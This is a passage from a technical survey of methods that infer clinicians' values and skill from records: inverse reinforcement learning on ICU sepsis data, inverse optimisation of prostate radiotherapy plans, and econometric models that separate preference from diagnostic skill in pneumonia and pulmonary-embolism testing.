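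The missing information may be elsewhere in the database. When Zhang and colleagues looked for situations in which doctors disagree about how to treat low blood pressure, they regrouped similar patients several times as clinicians suggested more features, and ended with 123 variables, including past treatments. In two of the 19 situations they found, doctors were split between a vasopressor alone and a vasopressor with fluid. Patients in one had already received a lot of fluid and needed extra oxygen, so a doctor might fear that more fluid would enter their lungs, while patients in the other had already received high doses of vasopressor. The model of Benac and colleagues doesn't include past treatments, so part of its 5.6 could come from facts that a researcher can look up.

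Zhang and colleagues also found a pattern that looks more like error. Doctors tended to give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure was only slightly low and whose other results were not worrying. Two of the three reward functions the researchers tried recommended no treatment. The doctors may have been reacting to blood pressure alone, though they may have seen something at the bedside that justified the drugs.

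Comparing treatment across shifts can help show whether an unusual decision stems from the patient or the doctor, since intensive-care patients stay through many shift changes. If a patient keeps getting unusual treatment from one doctor after another, the likely cause is something about the patient, such as a weak heart that nobody charted or a family's request. If the unusual treatment stops when the doctor goes home and recurs with her other patients, the cause is more likely to be her habits, beliefs, skill or values. This comparison can mislead because a new doctor may just continue the last one's plan. It also requires records of who made each decision, which MIMIC-IV often lacks for bedside treatment.

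Outcomes can help show why a doctor departs from the consensus if patients are assigned to doctors more or less at random. A doctor who departs from it because she knows more should get better results than colleagues who follow it with similar patients, and one who departs by mistake should get worse results. A doctor with different values should do better on one outcome and worse on another, such as fewer irregular heartbeats but more kidney damage. Without random assignment, the comparison fails because patients who get unusual treatment may be sicker in ways the record doesn't show. The lack of a difference in death rates in the pruning study is therefore weak evidence. The departures may have made no difference, or the patients may have been very sick and their doctors may have treated them unusually well.

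An easier check would use the data researchers already have. They could fit a stay's perturbation to the first half of its decisions and see whether it predicts the second half. If it doesn't, the method has mostly been overfitting. If it does, the departures have a stable cause, which could be the patient's heart or the doctor's habits.

### Actions that doctors avoid

A doctor may also avoid a treatment that she would otherwise choose because something stops her. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer such limits from her decisions. It starts from a version of the usual model in which the doctor maximises her reward while keeping a second quantity, the cost, below a limit κ:

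$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \kappa.$$

In the inverse problem, the researcher usually supplies the reward and infers the cost, which might be the risk of a dangerous dose. The standard approach assumes that doctors never choose forbidden courses of care, and choose permitted ones more often when those earn a higher reward. If doctors avoid a treatment that would earn a high reward, the method infers that it is forbidden.

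Suppose the researcher assumes a reward that is two points higher for a high dose than for a low one. The softmax rule with β = 1 then predicts that 88% of patients will get the high dose. If none of 1,000 patients did, either a prohibition or a mistake in the assumed reward could explain it. If doctors considered the high dose eight points worse, they would give it to about 1 patient in 3,000, and a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. Because a limit and a strong dislike can produce the same record, the inferred limit is only as credible as the reward the researcher assumed.

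The medical work has mostly aimed to make software safer. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, began with a program that recommended worrying treatment for sepsis. It chose vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for doctors, and changed the dose by more than 0.75 from one step to the next in 21% of cases, compared with 2.5%. A fixed maximum dose would ignore differences in what patients can tolerate, so the researchers wanted to learn the limits from clinical practice. They used sepsis records from MIMIC-III in four-hour steps, with some further tests on ventilation, and let the limits depend on the patient's whole history.

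To learn what doctors avoid, the method needs examples of forbidden care, which hospital records don't label. Fang and colleagues trained a model to imitate doctors and predict how patients respond, then used it to generate courses of care with a very high total reward. They treated these courses as violations, reasoning that a program optimized for an unrealistic reward will tend to break the rules. They then fitted a cost function that is high for the generated courses and low for the real ones. Because the researchers labeled the generated courses as violations based only on how they were made, those courses may not break any rule that doctors follow.

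The results suggest that the method found something other than the doctors' own limits. When the inferred cost was combined with the best-performing treatment program, the resulting policy's highest vasopressor dose was 0.11. Typical doses range from 0.1 to 0.2, and doctors went above 0.75 in 2.3% of cases. Doctors therefore don't consider such high doses off limits, although they may reserve them for patients who are close to death. The policy's doses may still be safer for software to recommend.

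Fang and colleagues also report that patients with higher costs were more likely to die, and take this as a sign that the cost reflects the quality of decisions. But the cost also rose with lactate and the organ-failure score, which are both high in very sick patients. Those patients die more often even when their doctors make no mistakes, so the cost function may partly measure how sick patients are.

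Even a perfect method would show only that doctors avoid an action, not why. If nobody on a ward ever starts a certain vasopressor at night, the doctors may think the drug is too dangerous when fewer staff are watching the patient. But the hospital may also require approval from a senior doctor, and the senior doctors go home at six, or the night pharmacy may not stock the drug. Only the first explanation reflects what the doctors value.

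The difference matters for changing practice on the ward. Stocking the drug at night would change practice only if the drug had been unavailable, and dropping the approval rule would do so only if the rule had been the obstacle. Researchers can tell these cases apart using evidence from outside the treatment record, such as pharmacy stock lists, dated protocols and refused orders. Comparing care before and after a protocol change would be especially informative, but this is difficult in MIMIC-IV because its random date shifts hide the exact dates each patient was on the ward.

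## Objective weights recovered from treatment plans

Radiotherapy avoids some of these difficulties because each plan is a single decision, recorded in full, and the planning software can calculate the dose that each organ will receive. Operations researchers study such plans with inverse optimisation. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) defines this as finding an objective, or a set of constraints, that makes observed decisions exactly or approximately optimal. IRL does the same for decisions made in sequence.

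### From a plan to its weights

In intensity-modulated radiotherapy, a planner sets the strength of thousands of narrow beams. For prostate cancer, the beams should deliver a high dose to the prostate and as little as possible to the bladder, the rectum and the tops of the thigh bones. The software looks for the plan *x* that solves the forward problem:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_k \alpha_k f_k(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x \in X.$$

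Each *f*<sub>k</sub> is a penalty, such as the average dose to the rectum, and α<sub>k</sub> is its weight. *X* is the set of plans that respect limits such as the machine's maximum beam strength. Planners usually find the weights by trial and error. The inverse problem is to find weights that make the plan the physician accepted the best one available, or as close to the best as possible.

Suppose a strip of tissue contains both tumour and rectal wall, and *x* is the dose it receives as a share of the full dose. The software minimises α<sub>1</sub>*x*² + α<sub>2</sub>(1 − *x*)², where the first term penalises dose to the rectum and the second penalises underdosing the tumour. At the minimum the two pulls balance, so α<sub>1</sub>*x* = α<sub>2</sub>(1 − *x*), and

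$$\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2} = \frac{1-x}{x}.$$

An accepted plan with *x* = 0.2 therefore implies a ratio of 4.

Now suppose the machine can't deliver more than 0.2 to this strip. A planner with a ratio of 4 still chooses 0.2. A planner who weights the two penalties equally would prefer 0.5 but chooses 0.2 because of the limit, and so does one who doesn't care about the rectum at all. Only planners with a ratio above 4 would go lower. The same plan now shows only that the ratio is at most 4, and a researcher who didn't know about the limit would report 4 for every planner who chose 0.2.

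More plans for the same patient wouldn't help. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear problems, in which penalties and limits are all straight lines. The best decision in these problems is almost always at a corner of the set of allowed decisions. A range of weights makes that corner optimal, and observing the same decision again can't narrow the range. A patient with a different limit might help. If the machine could deliver 0.4 to the strip in a second patient and the planner chose 0.3, the ratio would be 2.3, provided the planner used the same weights for both.

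The researcher also has to know which limits actually constrain the physician. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) notes that earlier radiotherapy studies used accepted plans whether or not those plans met clinical guidelines. It infers the limits instead of the weights. If physicians often accept plans that break a guideline limit, a plan that sits exactly on the limit may reflect the physician's choice rather than a constraint.

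Even so, a plan usually reveals more about its weights than a bedside record does. The dose can take any value, so a plan away from the limits gives an equation for the weights, whereas a record with five dose levels gives only a range. The researcher also doesn't have to guess a discount factor or the patient's condition in four hours. But the equation depends on the penalties the researcher chose. If the example used cubes instead of squares, the same plan would imply a ratio of 16. And a planner may put a high weight on the rectum either because she thinks rectal injury is terrible or because she believes a given dose is very likely to cause it.

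### Plans that no weights make optimal

In 2014 Chan, Craig, Lee and Sharpe applied the method to prostate cancer and showed that past, clinically approved treatments could supply suitable weights, according to *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Lee and Terekhov, 2015). Chan, Lee and Terekhov measured how well a chosen list of objectives explains one patient's plan from the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, and added objectives from a pool of 18 to improve the fit. Adding objectives never worsens the best possible fit, so a good fit doesn't show that the planner had each one in mind.

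Real plans are often not optimal under any weights, because a planner working by trial and error stops when the plan is good enough. Suppose the accepted plan for the strip has a rectum penalty of 0.09 and a tumour penalty of 0.64. This plan is inefficient, since *x* = 0.3 has the same rectum penalty and a tumour penalty of only 0.49. The researcher has to decide which efficient plan is nearest. Shrinking both penalties by the same proportion gives *x* = 0.27 and a weight ratio of 2.7, while reducing both by the same amount gives *x* = 0.225 and a ratio of 3.4. Because the recovered weights depend on this choice, Chan and Lee (2017), in *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization*, compare the weights that different inverse models recover from historical prostate plans.

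Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, calls the usual answer in such cases "compromise weights" and proposes finding weights whose best solution is better than the observed decision on every objective. For the strip, any *x* between 0.2 and 0.3 is better on every objective, so any weight ratio between 2.3 and 4 qualifies. If the planner ran out of time, weights in this range are a reasonable guess at what she wanted, assuming she would have welcomed every improvement.

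In *Objective Selection for Cancer Treatment*, Ajayi, Lee and Schaefer (2022) asked which objectives matter as well as how much. They considered 32 candidate objectives, including the maximum dose to each organ and the average dose above various thresholds, and used 24 prostate data sets from the earlier studies. To measure fit, they divided the accepted plan's weighted penalty by the lowest that any allowed plan could achieve with the same weights. A score of 1 is a perfect fit, and 1.10 means the accepted plan's penalty was 10% above the lowest achievable.

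| Objectives | Weights | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | Separate for each patient | 1.14 | 1.05–1.30 |
| Six, chosen for each patient | Separate for each patient | 1.15 | 1.05–1.31 |
| Six, the same for everyone | Separate for each patient | 1.16 | 1.06–1.32 |
| The same for everyone | The same for everyone | 1.28 | 1.08–1.77 |

Six objectives explain the plans almost as well as 32, which is useful for building planning software, but they are weaker evidence of what planners wanted. For the fourth patient, one search chose six objectives that ignored the thigh bones and scored 1.088. Another search, required to choose one objective for each of six structures, included both thigh bones and scored 1.090. These scores are too close to tell whether the planner cared about the thigh bones. However, every search for every patient chose the maximum dose to the bladder or to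 the rectum, which is stronger evidence of what planners wanted.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the objectives closely represent hidden clinical preferences, because plans rebuilt from them resembled the originals. They compared dose-volume histograms, curves that show how much of an organ receives at least a given dose. In 23 of the 24 patients, the rebuilt bladder curve was closer to the original, by one measure of distance, than the average from 20 randomly chosen sets of objectives. By another measure, it was closer in only 15 patients, and doing better than random objectives is weak evidence that the recovered ones represent clinicians' preferences.

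Even with all 32 objectives, the average plan was 14% worse than the best. Some planners may have stopped early. The list also left out dose-volume objectives, which are mathematically awkward, although clinicians commonly judge plans by dose-volume histograms. Part of the 14% could also come from the input plans, which the earlier researchers had reconstructed by using an optimisation program to imitate dose distributions from Princess Margaret.

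### Weights that follow the anatomy

The last row of the table fits worst because it makes all patients share one set of weights. Boutilier, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Models for predicting objective function weights in prostate cancer IMRT*, found that the weights vary with patients' anatomy, so the variation does not necessarily mean that planners value the bladder or rectum differently from one patient to the next. They inferred weights for 315 treated patients and then predicted those weights from anatomy, mainly from how far the bladder and rectum overlapped an enlarged outline of the target. Compared with using the average weights for everyone, their simplest model improved the predicted bladder weights by 73% and the predicted rectum weights by 74%.

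A planner with stable aims could produce this pattern. Suppose she always gives the tumour as much dose as she can while keeping the rectum's dose at 0.2. In the first patient, the rectum receives the same dose as the tumour strip, so *x* is 0.2 and the ratio is 4. In a second patient, the rectum lies further away and receives half the strip's dose. She can now raise *x* to 0.4, and the penalty on the rectum becomes α<sub>1</sub>(*x*/2)². The weights that make this plan optimal have a ratio of 6, up from 4, although she followed the same rule for both patients.

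Boutilier and colleagues treated the inferred weights as the correct answers for their models to predict, so their success shows that the weights follow regular patterns but doesn't establish what they mean. Using predicted weights instead of average weights also reduced the error in the weights more than the error in the resulting plans. The shares of the rectum and bladder receiving at least 70 gray, a high dose, were 35% and 29% closer to the clinical plan, respectively, than with average weights. One would expect the smaller improvement in the plans if quite different weights can lead to similar plans.

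Goli, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *A small number of objective function weight vectors is sufficient*, report a region of acceptable weights for each plan instead of a single point. The region's size and shape show how sensitive the patient's plan is to changes in the weights. If a few sets of weights are enough for automated planning across many patients, as they state in the title, these regions must be large enough to overlap. A difference between two planners' weights may then be too small to affect their patients.

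### Where the planner started

Inverse optimisation uses only the finished plan, not the steps that led to it. Planners often start from settings that somebody else chose. In *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning in Head-and-Neck Cancer Proton Therapy* (2025), automated planners start from a default set of priorities and make one of 22 possible adjustments at a time. A human planner who works this way and stops at the first acceptable plan will leave many priorities at their default values. Inverse optimisation would treat those values as her preferences, although the software's maker may have chosen them.

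Templates cause a similar problem on a larger scale. If a department reuses the settings of an old plan for every new prostate patient, hundreds of plans will have the same weights because one person once chose them, and a researcher might mistake this for a consensus. Time pressure is harder to recognise, because rushed planners and unskilled planners may produce plans that are inefficient in the same way. None of the prostate studies separates these causes, and the finished plans don't contain the information needed to do so.

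Newer work on automated planning also raises the question of whose preferences the plans reflect. *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026) trains a model on 900 plans delivered to patients at five centres in three countries, so its data preserve the differences between clinicians and between institutions. A public collection of plans lacks those differences because a single automated system generated them all. The paper also criticizes a rival model for assuming, without support from clinical evidence, that each institution has fixed planning preferences.

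Recording clinicians' adjustments to treatment plans would help researchers infer their preferences. *ALMo* (2026) presents an interactive system, built around aims and limits, for planning internal radiation treatment of cervical cancer. If a system like this logged every change, researchers could see when a clinician relaxed the limit on the rectum to increase the tumour dose and kept the result. She would have seen both plans and chosen between them. Researchers could learn much less from priorities she never changed, but they could use the log to identify them.

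### When the patient chooses

Researchers have also applied inverse optimisation to decisions that they attribute to patients. In a living-donor liver transplant, a healthy person gives part of their liver, so the patient has some control over the date. *Are Living-Donor Liver Transplants Timed to Maximize Life Expectancy?* (2008) compared the timing of 387 transplants with the timing that maximised life expectancy in a model. About 85% of the patients had the operation at a lower MELD score, and so in better health, than was optimal in the model. The model's estimate of life expectancy was about 1,310 days shorter on average with the actual timing than with the optimal timing.

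Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010), in *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, assumed that patients had timed their transplants well and inferred their preferences from that timing. The method starts by counting every day of life equally, then adjusts the value of days in different states of health until the patient's timing is optimal. They illustrated it with one patient who had an early transplant. Days before the transplant lost some value, but days after it kept their full value, which surprised the researchers.

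A simple case suggests why. Suppose a patient can expect nine years of life after a transplant now, or one more year of illness followed by 8.6 years after a later transplant. Waiting gives 9.6 years in total, so a patient who chooses the transplant now must value the year of illness at no more than 0.4 years of life after the transplant. Reducing the value of life after the transplant would make the early operation harder to justify, so the method would leave that value unchanged. The choice also gives only an upper bound on the value of the year of illness. Many inverse methods report the values closest to the starting guess, so here they would report 0.4 even if the patient thought a year of illness was worth nothing.

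Erkin and colleagues suggest their result may arise because the patient had a poor quality of life before the transplant or wanted to end the waiting. In *Optimal Liver Acceptance Policies for Risk-Sensitive Patients*, Batun, Schaefer and Roberts (2010) consider whether patients' attitudes to risk explain early transplants. The patient's values may also have influenced the timing less than the method assumes, for example if the donor was free only that month or the surgeon recommended an early date.

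### Care compared with a recommended pathway

Health agencies publish clinical pathways, which set out the recommended steps for treating a disease. Chan, Eberg and colleagues (2019), in *An Inverse Optimization Approach to Measuring Clinical Pathway Concordance*, used them to score the care of patients with stage III colon cancer in Ontario. They represented the possible steps as a network, with a weight on each move between steps, and looked for weights that gave the two recommended routes the lowest total weight. Clinical experts added restrictions, for example that completing chemotherapy must be at least as good as receiving part of it.

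Many sets of costs satisfied these conditions. To choose among them, Chan and colleagues used the records of 763 patients diagnosed in 2010, 257 of whom had died within four years. They picked costs that gave the survivors' routes low total costs and the other patients' routes high ones. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that care followed the pathway exactly. They tested the score on 4,242 patients diagnosed between 2012 and 2016. An increase of 0.1 in the score was associated with a 20% lower risk of death at any given time (95% confidence interval 16% to 23%), after adjusting for age, other illnesses, cancer stage and several other factors.

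The researchers also reversed the second step, choosing costs that favoured the routes of patients who died. These costs fitted the recommended pathways just as well, but before adjustment, an increase of 0.1 in the new score was associated with a 35% higher risk of death. After adjustment, the association either disappeared or remained in the wrong direction. The pathways alone therefore don't determine how serious each departure is. Because the researchers used survival data to determine this, the costs are weak evidence of what Ontario's clinicians valued.

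Chan and colleagues wanted to measure the health system, and deliberately made no allowance for congestion or a patient's particular circumstances, leaving these for later investigation. Extra imaging and emergency department visits accounted for much of the departure from the pathway. *Inverse Optimization on Hierarchical Networks* (2021) extended the approach to breast cancer and also found that additional activities were the main source of departures. An extra scan counts the same in this kind of score whether a doctor ordered it out of caution or because the first hospital never sent its images.

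## Separating preference from diagnostic skill in testing and treatment data

A pathway score ignores what an extra scan found, but economists who study medical testing use the result. A doctor who orders many scans and finds little may be very afraid of missing a disease, or she may be bad at telling which patients have it. Her orders can look the same either way. But a fearful doctor who is good at diagnosis will miss fewer cases than a doctor who is bad at it, so a researcher who sees outcomes as well as choices can sometimes distinguish preferences from skill.

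### A threshold that depends on skill

Currie and colleagues set out a model that makes the distinction precise. A doctor chooses between an intensive treatment, such as a caesarean section, and a less intensive one. High-need patients do better with the intensive treatment and low-need patients do better without it. The doctor can't see which kind of patient she has. She sees a signal *T*, which stands for her overall impression of the case:

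$$T = \begin{cases} +1 + \varepsilon/\gamma & \text{if the patient is high-need,} \\ -1 + \varepsilon/\gamma & \text{if the patient is low-need.} \end{cases}$$

Here ε is random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and γ is the doctor's diagnostic skill, with higher values meaning less noise in the signal. A low-need patient gives a misleading signal above zero 16% of the time when γ = 1 and 2% of the time when γ = 2.

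The doctor gives the intensive treatment when *T* reaches her threshold τ. The threshold that best serves her aims is

$$\tau = \frac{b}{\gamma^2}, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{\Delta_L}{\Delta_H} + \ln\frac{p_L}{p_H}\right].$$

Δ<sub>H</sub> and Δ<sub>L</sub> are what the clinician gains by choosing correctly for a high-need and a low-need patient, respectively. The stakes, Δ<sub>L</sub>/Δ<sub>H</sub>, measure how bad overtreatment is compared with undertreatment. *p*<sub>H</sub> is the share of her patients she believes to be high-need before she examines anyone, and *p*<sub>L</sub> is the remaining share.

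The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A signal of *T* multiplies the odds that the patient is high-need by e<sup>2γ²*T*</sup>, and she treats once the updated odds reach Δ<sub>L</sub>/Δ<sub>H</sub>. This is Pauker and Kassirer's rule again, with Δ<sub>L</sub> as the harm and Δ<sub>H</sub> as the benefit, so skill doesn't change the probability at which she treats, only how strong a signal she needs to reach it.

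| Doctor | Stakes ratio | Believed share of high-need patients | Skill γ | Threshold τ | High-need patients treated | Low-need patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled | 1 | 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| More skilled | 1 | 10% | 2 | 0.27 | 93% | 0.5% |
| Less skilled, expects more need, minds overtreatment more | 3.86 | 30% | 1 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |

The doctors in the top two rows have the same values and beliefs, and both treat when they are at least 50% sure a patient is high-need. If 10% of patients are high-need, the less skilled doctor treats 6.2% of patients and the more skilled doctor treats 9.8%. An observer who ignored skill would think the less skilled doctor was more reluctant to treat.

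A researcher who knows what share of high-need patients a doctor treats (her true positive rate, TPR) and what share of low-need patients she treats (her false positive rate, FPR) can recover both skill and threshold:

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(TPR) - z(FPR)\right], \qquad \tau = -\frac{z(TPR)+z(FPR)}{z(TPR)-z(FPR)},$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Rates of 46% and 1.8% give *z* values of −0.10 and −2.10, so γ is 1 and τ is 1.10.

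A doctor's skill and threshold are not enough to identify her values. The doctor in the bottom row has the same skill and threshold as the one in the top row, but she thinks overtreatment is 3.86 times as bad as undertreatment and believes that 30% of her patients are high-need. The two rates determine *b*, which fixes only the product of the stakes ratio and the odds *p*<sub>L</sub>/*p*<sub>H</sub>. Here the product is 9, which could come from a stakes ratio of 1 and odds of 9, or from a stakes ratio of 3.86 and odds of 2.33. Currie and colleagues describe *b* as a summary of the doctor's preferences, but it also depends on her beliefs. To isolate her values, a researcher has to assume that her beliefs are accurate or ask her what they are.

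The stakes depend on surgical skill and fees as well as values. A better surgeon gains more by operating on the right patient, so her Δ<sub>H</sub> is larger. A fee for operating raises Δ<sub>H</sub> and lowers Δ<sub>L</sub>.

### When chance decides who reads the X-ray

Few doctors see comparable patients, so a doctor who treats a larger share of patients may have sicker ones. Researchers can set this explanation aside if patients are assigned to doctors almost by chance. Economists call this quasi-random assignment, rather than random assignment, because nobody deliberately randomized the patients.

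*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) studies how radiologists diagnose pneumonia, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Which radiologist reads an X-ray there depends largely on when the patient arrives and who is free. The researchers checked this and found that patient characteristics that strongly predict a missed diagnosis only weakly predicted which radiologist read the X-ray. Small imbalances remained in the full sample, but they were negligible in a subset of hospitals, where the main results also held.

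The study measures two rates for each radiologist. Her diagnosis rate is the share of her patients who are diagnosed with pneumonia. Her miss rate is the share of all her patients who go home without a diagnosis and come back with pneumonia within ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

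Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds for diagnosis, those who diagnosed more would miss less, because they would be accepting more false alarms to catch more disease. Some radiologists must therefore be better at reading X-rays than others.

We can sometimes rank two radiologists without knowing which patients had pneumonia. Suppose each is randomly assigned 1,000 patients. The first diagnoses pneumonia in 90 and misses 5 cases, while the second diagnoses it in 120 and misses 15. About the same number of patients in each group had the disease, so the second radiologist caught about 10 fewer cases. She also made 30 more diagnoses, so she must have diagnosed about 40 more healthy people. Her results are worse no matter how much weight one puts on each kind of error. If she had instead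 diagnosed 120 and missed only 2, she would have caught about 3 more cases than the first radiologist but raised about 27 more false alarms. That difference could reflect different preferences, less skill, or both.

Going further requires knowing how many of the 1,000 patients had pneumonia. Nobody knows this, because once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether she had it. If 50 were ill, the first radiologist caught 45 of them, or 90%, and wrongly diagnosed 4.7% of the healthy patients. If only 20 were, she caught 75% and wrongly diagnosed 7.7%. Currie and colleagues treat the diagnosis and miss rates as enough to determine each doctor's true and false positive rates. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, writing in their abstract that skill and preferences "may be partially identified" in settings like this one.

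In a fuller model, each radiologist receives a noisy signal of the patient's condition and picks the diagnostic threshold that best serves her aims. The signal's correlation with the true condition averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist acted as if a missed case were 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. This ratio ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th, which corresponds to diagnosing pneumonia once its probability reaches a threshold between 11% and 15%. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

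Radiologists' values look fairly similar, but the formula from Currie and colleagues shows that similar values can produce very different rates of diagnosis and missed cases. Suppose 5% of patients have pneumonia and every radiologist uses the ratio of 6.71. A less skilled radiologist (γ = 1) will diagnose pneumonia in 9.5% of patients and miss it in 1.6%, while a more skilled one (γ = 2) will diagnose it in 5.9% and miss it in 0.2%. The less skilled radiologist diagnoses more because she is unsure more often, and when unsure she would rather give antibiotics. Ordering her to diagnose as rarely as her colleague would make her miss more cases. Chan and colleagues likewise estimate that making diagnosis rates uniform could leave patients worse off, whereas improving skill would help them.

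The ratio of 6.71 depends on the radiologists' beliefs being right. If 5% of patients have pneumonia but radiologists think 10% do, the same thresholds in the simpler model imply a ratio of about 3.2. More accurate radiologists also wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them, so some of what the model measures as skill may be effort, which doctors can choose.

The ranking by skill depends on X-rays being assigned to radiologists by chance. If a hospital sent its hardest X-rays to one radiologist, she would diagnose more and miss more, and so appear unskilled. Information missing from the data is less of a problem here than in the intensive-care studies, because chance spreads it evenly across radiologists. If a radiologist notices something in the image that no database records, the method correctly counts this as skill. But it would also count better access to information as skill if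 only some radiologists had it, for example because emergency doctors phone the colleagues they know with a fuller history.

Variation in skill also undermines a common way of estimating whether treatments work. Researchers often compare patients who happened to get a doctor with a high treatment rate to patients whose doctor had a low one. This method assumes that the first doctor would treat everyone the second would, and others as well. That assumption fails when doctors rank patients differently. Applied to the X-rays, the method implies that diagnosing pneumonia, and so giving antibiotics, makes patients more likely to return with pneumonia.

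### When only the tested patients have results

Patients with missed pneumonia tend to return to hospital, but many people with a missed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, die outside hospital. Currie and colleagues point out that hospital claims then contain no sign of the missed diagnosis. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, therefore used only the results of scans that doctors ordered.

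The study used Medicare claims for 1.9 million emergency visits between 2000 and 2009. Doctors ordered a chest CT scan in 3.8% of visits, and 6.9% of the scans led to a hospital stay with a diagnosis of embolism. Scan rates ranged from 1.7% of patients among the tenth of doctors who scanned least to 8.2% among the tenth who scanned most. Medicare doesn't pay the emergency doctor for ordering a scan, which removes the most obvious financial motive.

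In their model, a doctor estimates each patient's chance of a positive scan from the patient's recorded characteristics, how ill her patients generally are, and things she notices that aren't in the claims. She orders the scan if the estimate exceeds her own threshold, which is a probability, like Pauker and Kassirer's.

Abaluck and colleagues estimate a doctor's threshold for ordering a scan from the patients who only just got one. If a doctor scans everyone with at least a 3% chance of a positive result, about 3% of these borderline patients will test positive. The average share of positive scans is a poor measure of the threshold because a doctor with very sick patients will find many clots however freely she scans. The study defines borderline patients as the tenth of scanned patients to whom the model gave the lowest probability of getting a scan. For doctors with too few of them, it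 extrapolates from the pattern among other doctors.

The average threshold was 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, so doctors' thresholds varied widely. Doctors who scanned more also found clots in a smaller share of their scans, as one would expect if they had lower thresholds.

Translating 5.6% into values is harder, because it is the chance of a positive scan and some positives are false. Abaluck and colleagues take from the medical literature a false positive rate of 4% and a sensitivity (the share of real clots that the scan detects) of 83%. At those rates, a 5.6% chance of a positive scan means a 2.0% chance of a clot, so the average doctor acts as if finding one clot were worth about 48 needless scans. If there were no false positives, the chance of a clot would be 6.7% and the ratio about 14. The researchers know of only one study that measured the false positive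 rate.

Their conclusion about overtesting is just as sensitive. They compare each doctor's threshold with the one that is best for society, given the cost of scans and treatment and a value of $1 million per life in this elderly group.

| Assumed false positive rate | Best threshold | Doctors below it |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.2% | 84% |
| 3% | 5.0% | 67% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 10% |

Most of the overtesting would make sense if doctors acted as if false positives never happened, and much of it if they ignored what scans and treatment cost. Ignoring false positives reflects a mistaken belief, but ignoring cost may reflect a considered view that doctors shouldn't think about money when treating a patient. Neither explains why doctors differ so much, unless their beliefs or their attitudes to cost also differ. Abaluck and colleagues say they can't distinguish a doctor with a low threshold for testing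 from one who wrongly thinks her patients are at high risk.

### Errors in judging risk, or different values for different patients

The same study also tests whether doctors scan the right people. If they judge risk well, patients with a condition that raises the share of positive scans should also get more scans, other things being equal, but these patients often didn't.

| Patients | Scanned (compared with other patients) | Positive scans (compared with other patients) |
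|---|---|---|
| In hospital within the past 30 days | 4.7% (3.8%) | 19.8% (6.6%) |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7% (3.8%) | 10.2% (6.8%) |
| Black patients | 3.1% (3.9%) | 8.5% (6.8%) |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 4.7% (3.6%) | 5.2% (7.4%) |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 3.8% (3.8%) | 5.7% (7.9%) |

After adjusting for other risk factors, Abaluck and colleagues estimate that doctors understate the clot risk from a recent hospital stay by 10.7 percentage points and overstate the clot risk from the lung disease by 1.8. Lung and heart disease, like a clot, cause breathlessness or chest pain. Doctors seem to react to current symptoms and give too little weight to the patient's history, though doctors in the emergency department may not have had that history.

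In a simulation where doctors kept their thresholds but weighed the risk factors correctly, scans rose from 71,314 to 81,410 and positive results from 5,019 to 7,526. The researchers estimate that misjudging who is at risk does more than four times as much harm as overtesting. Most of the gain remained when they estimated the weights on half the data and applied them to the other half, so chance patterns in the data account for little of it.

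This evidence of mistaken beliefs is weaker than it looks, because doctors might have a different threshold for each kind of patient, and Abaluck and colleagues concede that their method can't tell the difference. For instance, doctors were less likely to scan patients with metastatic cancer, and the model implies that they understated these patients' risk by 7.3 points. They may have misjudged the risk, or some of these patients may have been close to death and neither they nor their doctors wanted another scan. Abaluck and colleagues reply that most of the conditions have no obvious link to the value of finding a clot, and that doctors undertest younger patients, who have more years to gain. Their estimates by age don't support the second claim very clearly, since the understatement of risk is 1.2 points at ages 65 to 69 and 2.1 points at 85 to 89.

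The same problem is more serious in the figures for Black patients. Doctors may have wrongly believed that these patients were at lower risk, or they may have cared less about missing a clot in them. Currie and colleagues suggest that such disparities could also arise because a doctor who communicates poorly with some patients gets a noisier signal from them, which is a lack of skill in the model. These three explanations would call for different remedies.

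Abaluck and colleagues allow doctors to know things that the claims omit, but their central assumption is that this extra knowledge is equally informative for every kind of patient. Suppose a doctor whose threshold for scanning is a 5% risk sees two groups of 100 patients. In the first group, she can tell at the bedside which 50 patients have a 6% risk and which 50 have a 2% risk. In the second, all of whom were recently in hospital, she can tell which 10 have a 30% risk and which 90 have a 2% risk. She scans half of the first group, with 6% positive, and a tenth of the second, with 30% positive. She appears to badly underrate the risk associated with a recent hospital stay, even though she judged every patient correctly.

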